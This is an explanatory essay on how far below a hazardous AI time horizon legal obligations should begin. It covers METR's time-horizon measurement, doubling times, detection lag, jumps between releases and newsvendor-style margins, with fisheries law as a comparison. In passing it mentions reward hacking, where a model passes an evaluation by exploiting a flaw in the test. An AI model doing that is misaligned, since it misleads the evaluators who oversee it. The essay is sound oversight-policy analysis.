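# Precautionary buffers: how far below a hazardous AI time horizon legal obligations should begin

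## Time horizons, regulatory triggers and buffers

In AI regulation, a precautionary buffer is the gap between the level of capability at which a legal duty begins and the higher level at which a danger arises. The duty might be to protect a model against theft, to let outsiders test it, or to monitor what it does inside its developer. The danger might be automated AI research, in which models do so much of the work of building their successors that people can no longer keep up with the results. Measuring a buffer requires a scale of capability, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this measurement in March 2025.

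### How METR derives a time horizon

To measure AI time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on self-contained computer tasks. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours.

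METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. The METR researcher David Rein says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that some people take far longer than others and METR does not want their times to dominate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite have no usable timings, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

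A model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, runs it several times on each task and scores every run as a success or a failure. Models succeed at most short tasks and fail at most long ones, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives $p = 0.8$.

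Take a model with these invented results:

| Length of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 14% |

The curve puts the 50% horizon at four hours, halfway between two and eight on a doubling scale, although no task here takes four hours. The slope $\beta$ is about 0.6 per doubling. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore means shortening the task by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) divided by 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings, which gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A statute that gave a number of hours without a success rate would therefore be ambiguous by two doublings or more. From here on, "time horizon" on its own means the 50% horizon.

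Counting in doublings is practical because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so each doubling has taken about the same time. But doublings may differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

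### What the number does not mean

A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human four hours, not to how long the model works unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

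A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an AI can do. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly because the dangers that most concern METR involve those fields and partly because a program can check the answers. The horizon can be very different in other fields. METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. The people who set the baseline times were also new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire could do on the first day than to what someone who knows the project could do in a day.

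Even within software, a 50% success rate is far from dependable. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could not hand it every task shorter than two hours and rely on the results. For a regulator worried about automated research, this means that a model may pass the stated horizon and still need constant human involvement, or may do damage well below that horizon if the dangerous work consists of tasks it is good at.

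### The terms of the problem

Kwa and colleagues asked when their trend would reach one working month, or about 167 hours. They chose a month for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system that could outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could also write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. A month is also about when a new employee begins to be useful, so a model at that level might pick up the context of a workplace as a person does. They could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm. Their choice supplies a concrete number, though it is far from a finding that danger begins at 167 hours.

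Suppose a legislature adopts 167 hours as the *hazardous horizon*, the time horizon at which it judges that a specified danger, here automated AI research, becomes real. The true value is uncertain, and research might turn out to be automatable at 60 hours or only at 600. The legislature sets the *trigger*, the measured level at which an obligation begins, at 84 hours. The *buffer* is the number of doublings from the trigger to the hazardous horizon, in this case one. A buffer of $n$ doublings puts the trigger at $167/2^n$ hours.

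Triggers can also be voluntary and use scales other than time horizons. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the AI developer Anthropic has a trigger in its own safety policy that applies when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much.

The remaining terms concern time, and a hypothetical example shows how they fit together. On 1 January, a model becomes the first to reach the trigger of 84 hours. The regulator learns of this on 1 February, and the obligation takes effect that day. The *detection lag*, the time between a model reaching a level and the responsible body knowing it, is one month. The developer has the required safeguard working on 1 August, so the *response time*, from the triggering of the obligation to a working safeguard, is six months. Meanwhile, on 1 June, another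 model becomes the first to reach the hazardous horizon of 167 hours. The *warning time*, from the first model at the trigger to the first model at the hazardous horizon, is five months, but detection and response take seven. The hazardous capability therefore exists for two months without the safeguard, which is called a *missed warning*.

In a second case, the dates are the same but models at 167 hours turn out to be poor researchers, perhaps because choosing what to investigate takes a kind of judgement that METR's tasks do not test. This is a *false alarm*, because the developer has spent six months building a safeguard against something that is absent or much further off than the legislature assumed. Nobody could have told the two cases apart in January from the measured horizon.

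The *doubling time* is the number of months it takes the longest measured horizon among leading models to double. It lets regulators convert a buffer into calendar time. METR estimates a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019 and a little over four months for the period since 2023.

### Why leave a gap, and why not a very large one

The simplest reason for a buffer is that safeguards take time to put in place. A developer that has to protect its model files against theft, or monitor agents working in its laboratories, must hire people, build systems and test them. If the obligation began at exactly 167 hours, this work would start only when a model reached the hazardous level. Detection adds further delay. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, publication can come much later, and METR doesn't evaluate some models. It also publishes an estimate only once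 a model is public, so its published figures don't cover models that a developer is using only internally.

Measurement error is also large enough to matter when setting a buffer. METR describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. An error of that size would use up a one-doubling buffer, since a model measured at 84 hours, the trigger in the example, might really be at 167. When METR (2026) re-estimated older models with a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, which would be enough to take a model from 100 hours to below an 84-hour trigger. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler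 (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A legal trigger therefore depends on a model's position on the trend, which is known much less precisely than the trend's speed.

The difficulty is worse at 84 hours than these figures suggest. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced that January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Showing that a model had reached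 the running example's trigger would require longer tasks or other evidence.

Models also improve in steps, because developers release them one at a time, and the next may have a much longer horizon than the last. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12, a little more than one doubling in a single release. A step of the same proportion could take the leading model from 75 hours, safely under the trigger, to 180 hours, past the hazardous horizon, with no model in between to set off the obligation. Some of the step may be measurement error, since the 95% confidence interval for the later model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but a regulator would still have had to act on the figure.

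These are all reasons for a lower trigger, but the legislature also has to consider the drawbacks of lowering it. The table shows the running example's trigger at increasing buffer sizes, along with models that METR has placed at or above each level.

| Buffer (doublings) | Trigger | A model past that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |
| 4 | 10 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) |
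| 5 | 5.2 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) |
| 8 | 39 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour) |
| 12 | 2.4 minutes | GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) |

A buffer of twelve doublings would put GPT-4, which succeeds about half the time at tasks comparable to looking up a fact on the web, under a law against automated AI research. A buffer of eight doublings would cover models that succeed half the time at what Kwa and colleagues regard as the smallest software tasks that could stand alone as a paid project. Safeguards against runaway research would serve no purpose at that level, but developers would still have to pay for them and regulators would still have to read the reports.

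A low trigger also catches more companies as time goes on. After the leading models pass it, other developers' models do too, including those from small firms and publishers of freely downloadable models. Eventually even models that are modest by the standards of their time exceed it. Unless the legislature raises the trigger, a rule written for a handful of leading laboratories comes to cover most of the industry, while the hazardous time horizon may still be several doublings away.

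If the legislature's best guess at the hazardous horizon is 167 hours, it has to decide how many doublings below that the obligations should begin. The buffer should be large enough that one ordinary release can't cross it, but small enough to exclude GPT-4.

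## How much warning a buffer gives

Neither a one-doubling buffer nor a five-doubling buffer comes close to covering GPT-4, but the five-doubling buffer gives a developer much more time to prepare. The length of each buffer in months depends on how fast time horizons are growing.

### From doublings to months

Suppose the longest horizon among leading models doubles every $D$ months. If a model reaches the trigger $T$ today, the longest horizon in $t$ months' time will be $T \times 2^{t/D}$ hours. The warning time $W$ is the value of $t$ at which this equals the hazardous horizon $H$. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

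$$W = D \times \log_2(H/T)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings in the buffer, so warning time is that number multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 84 hours to 167 is one doubling, so the five months of warning in the earlier example implied a doubling time of five months.

The table gives the warning time in months for three values of $D$: METR's estimates of 7 and 4.3 months, and the 3.6 months in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The triggers are for a hazardous horizon of 167 hours.

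| Buffer (doublings) | Trigger | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 hours | 3.6 | 4.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 42 hours | 7.2 | 8.6 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 hours | 10.8 | 12.9 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14.4 | 17.2 | 28 |
| 5 | 5.2 hours | 18.0 | 21.5 | 35 |

A buffer of one doubling gives about six months of warning only if the doubling time is towards the slow end of the range. At 3.6 months per doubling, six months of warning requires a buffer of about 1.7 doublings. Even that may be too small, since METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days, or just under three months, for models released since 2024 alone.

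All these figures are based on an assumed hazardous horizon of 167 hours. With a trigger at 21 hours and a doubling every 3.6 months, the warning would be 5.5 months if research turned out to be automatable at a horizon of 60 hours, and 17 months if it required 600 hours. With a trigger at 84 hours, there would be no warning if the hazardous horizon turned out to be 60 hours.

### Working back from the response time

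A legislature is more likely to know how long a safeguard takes to build than how many doublings it wants. It can turn the formula round. If the response takes $R$ months, the highest trigger that leaves enough time is:

$$T = H / 2^{R/D}$$

For a hazardous horizon of 167 hours, this gives the following triggers, with the buffer in brackets.

| Response time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
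|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53 hours (1.7) | 63 hours (1.4) | 92 hours (0.9) |
| 12 months | 17 hours (3.3) | 24 hours (2.8) | 51 hours (1.7) |
| 18 months | 5.2 hours (5.0) | 9.2 hours (4.2) | 28 hours (2.6) |

The doubling time affects the trigger more for slow responses because it is in the exponent. Between the fastest and slowest columns, the trigger changes by a factor of less than two for a six-month response and more than five for an 18-month response.

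Suppose the legislature needs 18 months, believes the doubling time is 7 months and sets the trigger at 28 hours. If horizons actually double every 3.6 months, it gets a little over nine months of warning, about half of what it needs. If it instead assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months and sets the trigger at 5.2 hours, but horizons actually double every 7 months, the obligations begin almost three years before the hazard. Developers then bear the cost of complying about a year and a half earlier than necessary.

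### Detection lag

Subtracting the detection lag $L$ from the warning time gives the usable warning:

$$U = D \times \log_2(H/T) - L$$

Testing takes at least one to two weeks, which is a small part of the lag. METR runs a model six times on each task, and these thousand or so runs could in theory finish in about a day. But staff must first set up access and choose the software that gives the model its tools. Runs often need restarting, and reviewers then check suspicious ones for reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the test.

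METR added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to its list in the month they were released, but publication has sometimes taken much longer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and METR did not list it until 3 February 2026. In May 2026 the list still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If one of these had been the first model to pass a trigger, a regulator relying on METR would not have known the trigger had been passed until METR listed a later model that also passed it.

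An obligation can also begin late because an estimate is revised. In the running example, the five-doubling trigger is 5.2 hours, or 313 minutes. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, which was too short to trigger the obligation. At the end of January, METR revised the estimate to 320 minutes, so the obligation would have begun about two months after the model's release. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon more than twice as long, came out in February.

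These delays are all counted from a model's release, but developers use their models before then. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) describe an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would not be released for months. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The comparison used a METR chart that dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Brinton found that the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average on a capability index. Those points don't convert directly into doublings of the time horizon, but the gap lasted for most of the year.

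Whether the months before a model's release shorten the warning depends on the danger. If the concern is public misuse, the hazard begins at release, and a regulator can date both the trigger and the hazard from releases. But automated research can begin as soon as a developer's own staff have the model, so the warning is shorter by the months between then and release.

Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and testing takes another two weeks, so the detection lag is 3.5 months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a one-doubling buffer leaves about three days of usable warning, and a two-doubling buffer leaves 3.7 months. If it doubles every 7 months, the same buffers leave 3.5 and 10.5 months.

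A law could shorten the lag by requiring developers to report internal measurements or by letting a regulator test models before release. There is some precedent for outside access. Anthropic let METR examine non-public evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator with its own legal right to the information could act on it without publishing it, though outsiders would struggle to check whether the regulator had acted in time.

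Another approach is to restrict what developers can do with a model before others have seen it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton would go further and allow only publicly released models in internal research. Under Patel's rule, a two-week evaluation could finish long before the model helped build its successor.

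Some models may be unsafe to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about this with models the companies already have. If a developer uses such a model for research but never releases it, a trigger based on public measurements will never detect it. The obligation for automated research therefore has to begin with internal use, whatever the rule on release.

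### Jumps between releases

The formula treats growth as smooth, but the longest horizon stays flat between releases and then jumps. The jump Cotra describes, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, was about 1.3 doublings, enough to cross a one-doubling buffer in a single release.

The size of the jump depends on whether the comparison covers one company's models or the whole industry's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out between the two Claude models, with a horizon of about six and a half hours, so the longest horizon in the industry rose by only 0.9 doublings when Claude Opus 4.6 arrived. Jumps of about that size had happened before. For example, on METR's revised figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, has one of 121 minutes. A law that applies to each developer when its own model passes the trigger has to allow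 for the larger jumps between one company's successive models.

A simplified case shows what jumps do to the warning time. Imagine that every new leading model is 1.26 doublings ahead of the last (the exact distance from 5 hours to 12). At an average pace of 3.6 months per doubling, a new one arrives every 4.5 months. With a one-doubling buffer, there are two possible outcomes:

- A model lands between the trigger and the hazardous horizon, and the warning is 4.5 months.
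- A model jumps over both, and there is no warning.

If the trigger is equally likely to fall anywhere between two releases, the second outcome, in which the obligation and the hazard arrive on the same day, has a chance of 0.26/1.26, or about one in five. The average warning, including those cases, is still 3.6 months, as in the first table. A two-doubling buffer always gives some warning, either 4.5 or 9.1 months, with the shorter time occurring about four times in ten. In those cases, a safeguard that takes six months would be late, although the first table shows 7.2 months for that buffer.

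The worst case is a model that stops just short of the trigger, followed by one that overshoots it by nearly a full jump. To be safe against this, the legislature can add the largest jump it expects, $J$ doublings, to the buffer:

$$\text{buffer} = \frac{R + L}{D} + J$$

For a six-month response at the fast pace with no detection lag, the buffer is 1.7 + 1.3 = 3 doublings, and the trigger falls from 53 hours to 21. Adding the 3.5-month lag raises the buffer to 3.9 doublings and lowers the trigger to about 11 hours, slightly below the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. In this example, allowing for lag and jumps more than doubles the buffer, from 1.7 doublings to 3.9.

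### If the doublings get shorter

So far the doubling time has been constant. If AI helps to build its successors, each doubling might take less time than the one before, and the shortest doublings would be those just before the hazardous horizon. Suppose each takes 10% less time than the last. When the first doubling after the trigger takes $D_1$ months, the warning from a buffer of $n$ doublings is:

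$$W = D_1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10 D_1 (1 - 0.9^n)$$

The table compares this with a constant pace, again in months.

| Buffer (doublings) | First takes 3.6 months, constant | First takes 3.6 months, shrinking | First takes 7 months, constant | First takes 7 months, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 14 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 21 | 19.0 |
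| 4 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 28 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 35 | 28.7 |

A small buffer loses little of its warning, but a five-doubling buffer loses 18%. A safeguard that takes 18 months to prepare, and would have been ready on time at the fast pace, is then more than three months late. Restoring the full 18 months would require a buffer of 6.6 doublings, which puts the trigger at a time horizon of about 1 hour 45 minutes, assuming the first doubling from that lower level also took 3.6 months.

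A shrinkage of 10% is modest compared with some recent figures. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those periods are roughly two doublings apart, so the shrinkage is about 15% per doubling, although each figure rests on a handful of models. There is also evidence that AI is contributing to the acceleration. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as writing that access to the Astra model before its general release raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. That is one manager's account of product work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024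 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

Doubling times cannot keep shrinking this way indefinitely. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite within three years. METR fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, to models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. Those data end before most of the reported acceleration, so they are weak evidence against it.

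Cotra has a different reason to distrust the last doubling, which is that a month-long project is usually easier to divide among several people than a one-hour task. She suggests that if AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign parts of a much larger project to others. The step from 84 hours to 167 might then take very little time or make little practical difference. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months of work. Even so, the possibility is a reason not to rely on a one-doubling buffer, because all of its warning comes from that step.

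### Buffers fixed in doublings or in months

A statute can define the buffer as a number of doublings. A buffer of three doublings below 167 hours, for example, sets the trigger at 21 hours. The trigger stays there until the law changes, so developers know in advance where their obligations begin. But the warning time depends on how fast time horizons grow. Three doublings take 21 months if the doubling time is 7 months, and less than 11 months if it is 3.6 months.

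Alternatively, the statute can set a fixed warning period in months and have a regulator recalculate the trigger as the doubling time changes. For 12 months of warning, the trigger would be 51 hours at a doubling time of 7 months and 17 hours at 3.6 months.

Suppose the regulator starts with the slow estimate and a trigger of 51 hours. When the leading model is at 30 hours, new measurements show that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The regulator lowers the trigger to 17 hours, which the leading model has already passed, so the obligations begin at once. Going from 30 hours to 167 takes about 2.5 doublings, which gives developers 8.9 months. That is less than the 12 months promised in the statute, but more than the 6.2 they would have had if the trigger had stayed at 51 hours. The regulator can therefore recover part of the lost time by recalculating, if it notices the change early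 enough. A yearly review would be too slow, since horizons would double more than three times between reviews.

The weakness of recalculation is that it turns uncertainty about the pace into much greater uncertainty about the trigger. Suppose the earlier doubling time was 4.3 months and the growth of horizons speeds up by the same factor as that of Anthropic's capabilities in METR's assessment. For 12 months of warning, the trigger would be 13.5 hours if the pace is 1.3 times as fast, 3.5 hours if it is twice as fast, and 30 minutes if it is three times as fast. All three paces fall within METR's interval, and a developer facing a 30-minute trigger would have good reason to contest the estimate in court.

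Forecasts can change just as abruptly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 would reach 167 hours a year later, while a 100-hour horizon would reach it in about three months.

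Extending the buffer to horizons between 2 and 30 minutes could add less warning than the formula predicts. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises across that range, so models could pass through those doublings quickly. For a hazardous horizon of 167 hours, this affects buffers of more than about eight doublings.

The better unit also depends on what has to happen during the warning time. Hiring security staff, building protected facilities and passing regulations all take calendar time, which is a reason to fix the buffer in months. But some safety work may speed up along with AI, for example if models write the monitoring software. More of that work then gets done in a given number of months, so a buffer fixed in doublings loses less of its value than the tables suggest. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes a similar point about what AI company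 employees know before outsiders do. During an intelligence explosion, a two-month lead could represent far more information than it does now, so it is "not a constant-sized yardstick".

A statute could combine the two methods by setting the trigger at 21 hours and requiring the regulator to lower it whenever the latest doubling time implies less than 12 months of warning. At 4.3 months per doubling the trigger would stay at 21 hours, and at 3.6 months it would drop to 17. A minimum of, say, 5 hours would prevent one very short estimate of the doubling time from extending the obligations to models with half-hour horizons. With that minimum, the statute would still give 12 months of warning as long as horizons took at least 2.4 months to double.

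## Decision models for choosing the size of a buffer

The buffers calculated so far cover the time needed for testing and building, but they treat the hazardous horizon as known. Twelve months of warning before a model reaches 167 hours is of little use if research can be automated at 17 hours. A legislature therefore has to lower the trigger further to allow for error in the estimated hazardous horizon. It also needs a way to decide how far to lower it, because each doubling added to the buffer makes developers pay for safeguards sooner.

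### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

The newsvendor model is a standard method in operations research for problems of this kind. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The seller wastes the purchase price of each unsold copy and loses a sale for each copy short, so the best number to buy depends on the likely demand and on how the two losses compare. The economist Francis Edgeworth used related reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold to cover depositors' withdrawals.

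For a safeguard, the unknown is the date the danger arrives. Let $s$ be the date the safeguard starts working and $F(s)$ the probability that the danger has arrived by then. Each month the safeguard runs before the danger exists has an early cost $c_e$, and each month the danger exists without the safeguard has a late cost $c_l$.

Now consider putting the safeguard off by a month. With probability $1 - F(s)$ the danger has not arrived, and the delay saves $c_e$. With probability $F(s)$ it has, and the delay costs $c_l$. Waiting pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

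$$c_e\,(1 - F(s)) = c_l\,F(s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(s) = \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_l}$$

If a month of lateness is 20 times as bad as a month of earliness, the right-hand side is 1/21, so the safeguard should be working by the date when the chance that the danger is already here reaches about 5%. If the two were equally bad, the legislature could wait until the chance was 50%.

The costs of starting obligations too early and too late affect the choice of buffer only through their ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost developers $100 million a month, and that each month of danger without them carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $200 billion. Starting a month late then has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is 20 times the cost of starting a month early.

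### A margin for the unknown hazardous horizon

To turn this probability into a number of hours, the legislature has to describe how unsure it is about the hazardous horizon. Horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to express the uncertainty in doublings. Suppose the base-2 logarithm of the hazardous horizon has a normal distribution (the bell curve), centred on 167 hours, with a standard deviation of two doublings. The true value then has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 42 and 668 hours, and a one-in-twenty chance of being below 17.

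In general, the true value has probability $p$ of lying more than $z\sigma$ doublings below the centre. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $z$ depends only on $p$: it is 1.645 for a 5% risk and 2.33 for 1%. The safeguard has to be working by the time the leading model reaches that lower level. The warning-time formula then requires the obligation to begin a further $R/D$ doublings below it, where $R$ is the response time and $D$ the doubling time:

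$$\text{buffer} = \frac{R}{D} + z\sigma$$

Measurement error belongs in $\sigma$ as well, because a model measured at the trigger may really be above it. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2}$$

where $\sigma_H$ is the uncertainty about the hazard and $\sigma_M$ the uncertainty of the measurement.

Take a response time of six months, a doubling time of 3.6 months, standard deviations of 2 doublings for the hazard and 0.5 for measurement, and an accepted risk of 5%:

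- The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{4 + 0.25}$, or 2.06 doublings.
- The margin is 1.645 × 2.06, or 3.4 doublings.
- The response takes 6/3.6, or 1.7 doublings.

The buffer totals about five doublings, which puts the trigger at 5 hours, slightly below the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. Two-thirds of it is needed only because the horizon at which AI becomes hazardous is unknown.

Better testing would do little to shrink the margin, which would still be 3.3 doublings even with perfect measurement. Halving the uncertainty about the hazard would cut it to 1.8 doublings. A regulator that wants a higher trigger should therefore spend more on finding out what level of capability makes research automatable than on measuring time horizons more precisely.

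At 3.6 months per doubling, the 3.4-doubling margin means the safeguard is ready about a year before the central estimate of when the danger arrives. The safeguard is still late in one case out of twenty, by three months on average. With no margin, it would be late half the time, by about six months on average. At a cost ratio of 20, the margin reduces the total expected cost of earliness and lateness by three-quarters.

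The buffer must also account for detection lag and jumps between releases. The 3.5-month lag from the earlier example adds one doubling. Jumps make the warning more variable but don't change its average, so adding the largest expected jump in full, as the worst-case method did, would be too much in a probability calculation. Jumps of 1.26 doublings contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.63, which raises the margin from 3.4 to about 3.5. The total buffer is then 6.2 doublings, which puts the trigger at about 2 hours 20 minutes.

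### The same formula in fisheries

Fisheries scientists have used margins of this form for decades. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, or ICES, advises governments on how much fish their fleets can take. For each well-studied stock it sets a danger limit, $B_{lim}$, which is the weight of spawning fish below which the stock is likely to produce fewer young. Nobody can weigh a stock directly, so ICES also sets a higher, precautionary level, $B_{pa}$. Magnusson, in *Bpa*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula from ICES's technical guidelines of 2017:

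$$B_{pa} = B_{lim} \times e^{1.645\,\sigma_B}$$

Here $\sigma_B$ is the standard error of the estimated stock, on a logarithmic scale. When the estimate equals the precautionary level $B_{pa}$, scientists can be 95% sure that the true stock is above the danger limit. With a standard error of 0.2 and a limit of 100,000 tonnes, $B_{pa}$ is 139,000 tonnes. The gap is again $z\sigma$ on a logarithmic scale. The precautionary level is above the limit because the danger is having too few fish.

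The formula accounts for errors in counting the fish but not for errors in locating the limit, which can be serious. ICES (2022) reported that for 32 of 79 stocks the danger limit was simply the smallest stock on record, which casts doubt on the limit's biological meaning. An AI law that copied the formula literally would have a margin of 0.8 doublings, covering only measurement error, but the example above needs 3.4.

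Setting the limit at the edge of past experience is workable for fish, since a well-managed stock can stay above its historical low for decades. The equivalent for AI would treat any horizon longer than those of existing models as hazardous. That limit would move with every leading release, and the leading developers would always be under the obligation.

American fisheries law creates a similar margin by a different method. Scientists estimate the catch above which overfishing begins, and managers then choose the probability, called P\*, that the permitted catch will exceed the true limit. The law caps P\* at 50%. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) estimates the size of the errors by comparing successive assessments of the same 17 stocks off the US west coast. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, one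 of the best-studied species, had put its 1985 spawning stock anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

On average, individual fish stock assessments reported an error of 18%, while the spread between assessments was 37%. Analysts had changed their assumptions, data and software from one assessment to the next, and no single assessment's error bars reflected the uncertainty from those choices. *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) later compared projected catch limits instead of past stock sizes and mostly found a larger spread, with log-scale standard deviations of 0.44 to 0.56, compared with the original 0.36.

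Time horizons show the same pattern. METR's re-estimates changed one older model's time horizon by more than a factor of two, so a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings for measurement error may be too small. Raising it to one doubling would add 0.3 doublings to the margin.

With a standard deviation of 0.36 and a P\* of 40%, the permitted catch is 9% below the overfishing limit. With a P\* of 5%, it would be 45% below. By the newsvendor rule, a 40% risk of overfishing makes sense if overshooting the limit does only one and a half times as much harm as undershooting it by the same amount. Managers can tolerate that risk partly because US law requires a rebuilding plan for any stock that falls too low. There is no obvious equivalent to such a plan for a loss of control over AI research.

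The managers also widen the buffer where they know less. They double the standard deviation for stocks with moderate data and quadruple it for those with poor data, so at the same P\* the cuts are 17% and 31%. An AI statute could likewise set a lower trigger for a developer that refuses outside testing, which would give developers a reason to allow it.

### What happens when tests miss the trigger

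A buffer protects people only if someone notices that an AI system has reached the trigger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the probability of noticing. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that each test checks for one level. A system's measured danger is the highest level at which a test detects danger. In their model, a test for a level above the system's true level always comes out negative, so there are no false positives.

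How well the tests cover each level $u$ is given by a detection rate $r(u)$. If a system's true level is $y$, the probability that testers have noticed it passing a threshold $y^*$ is:

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

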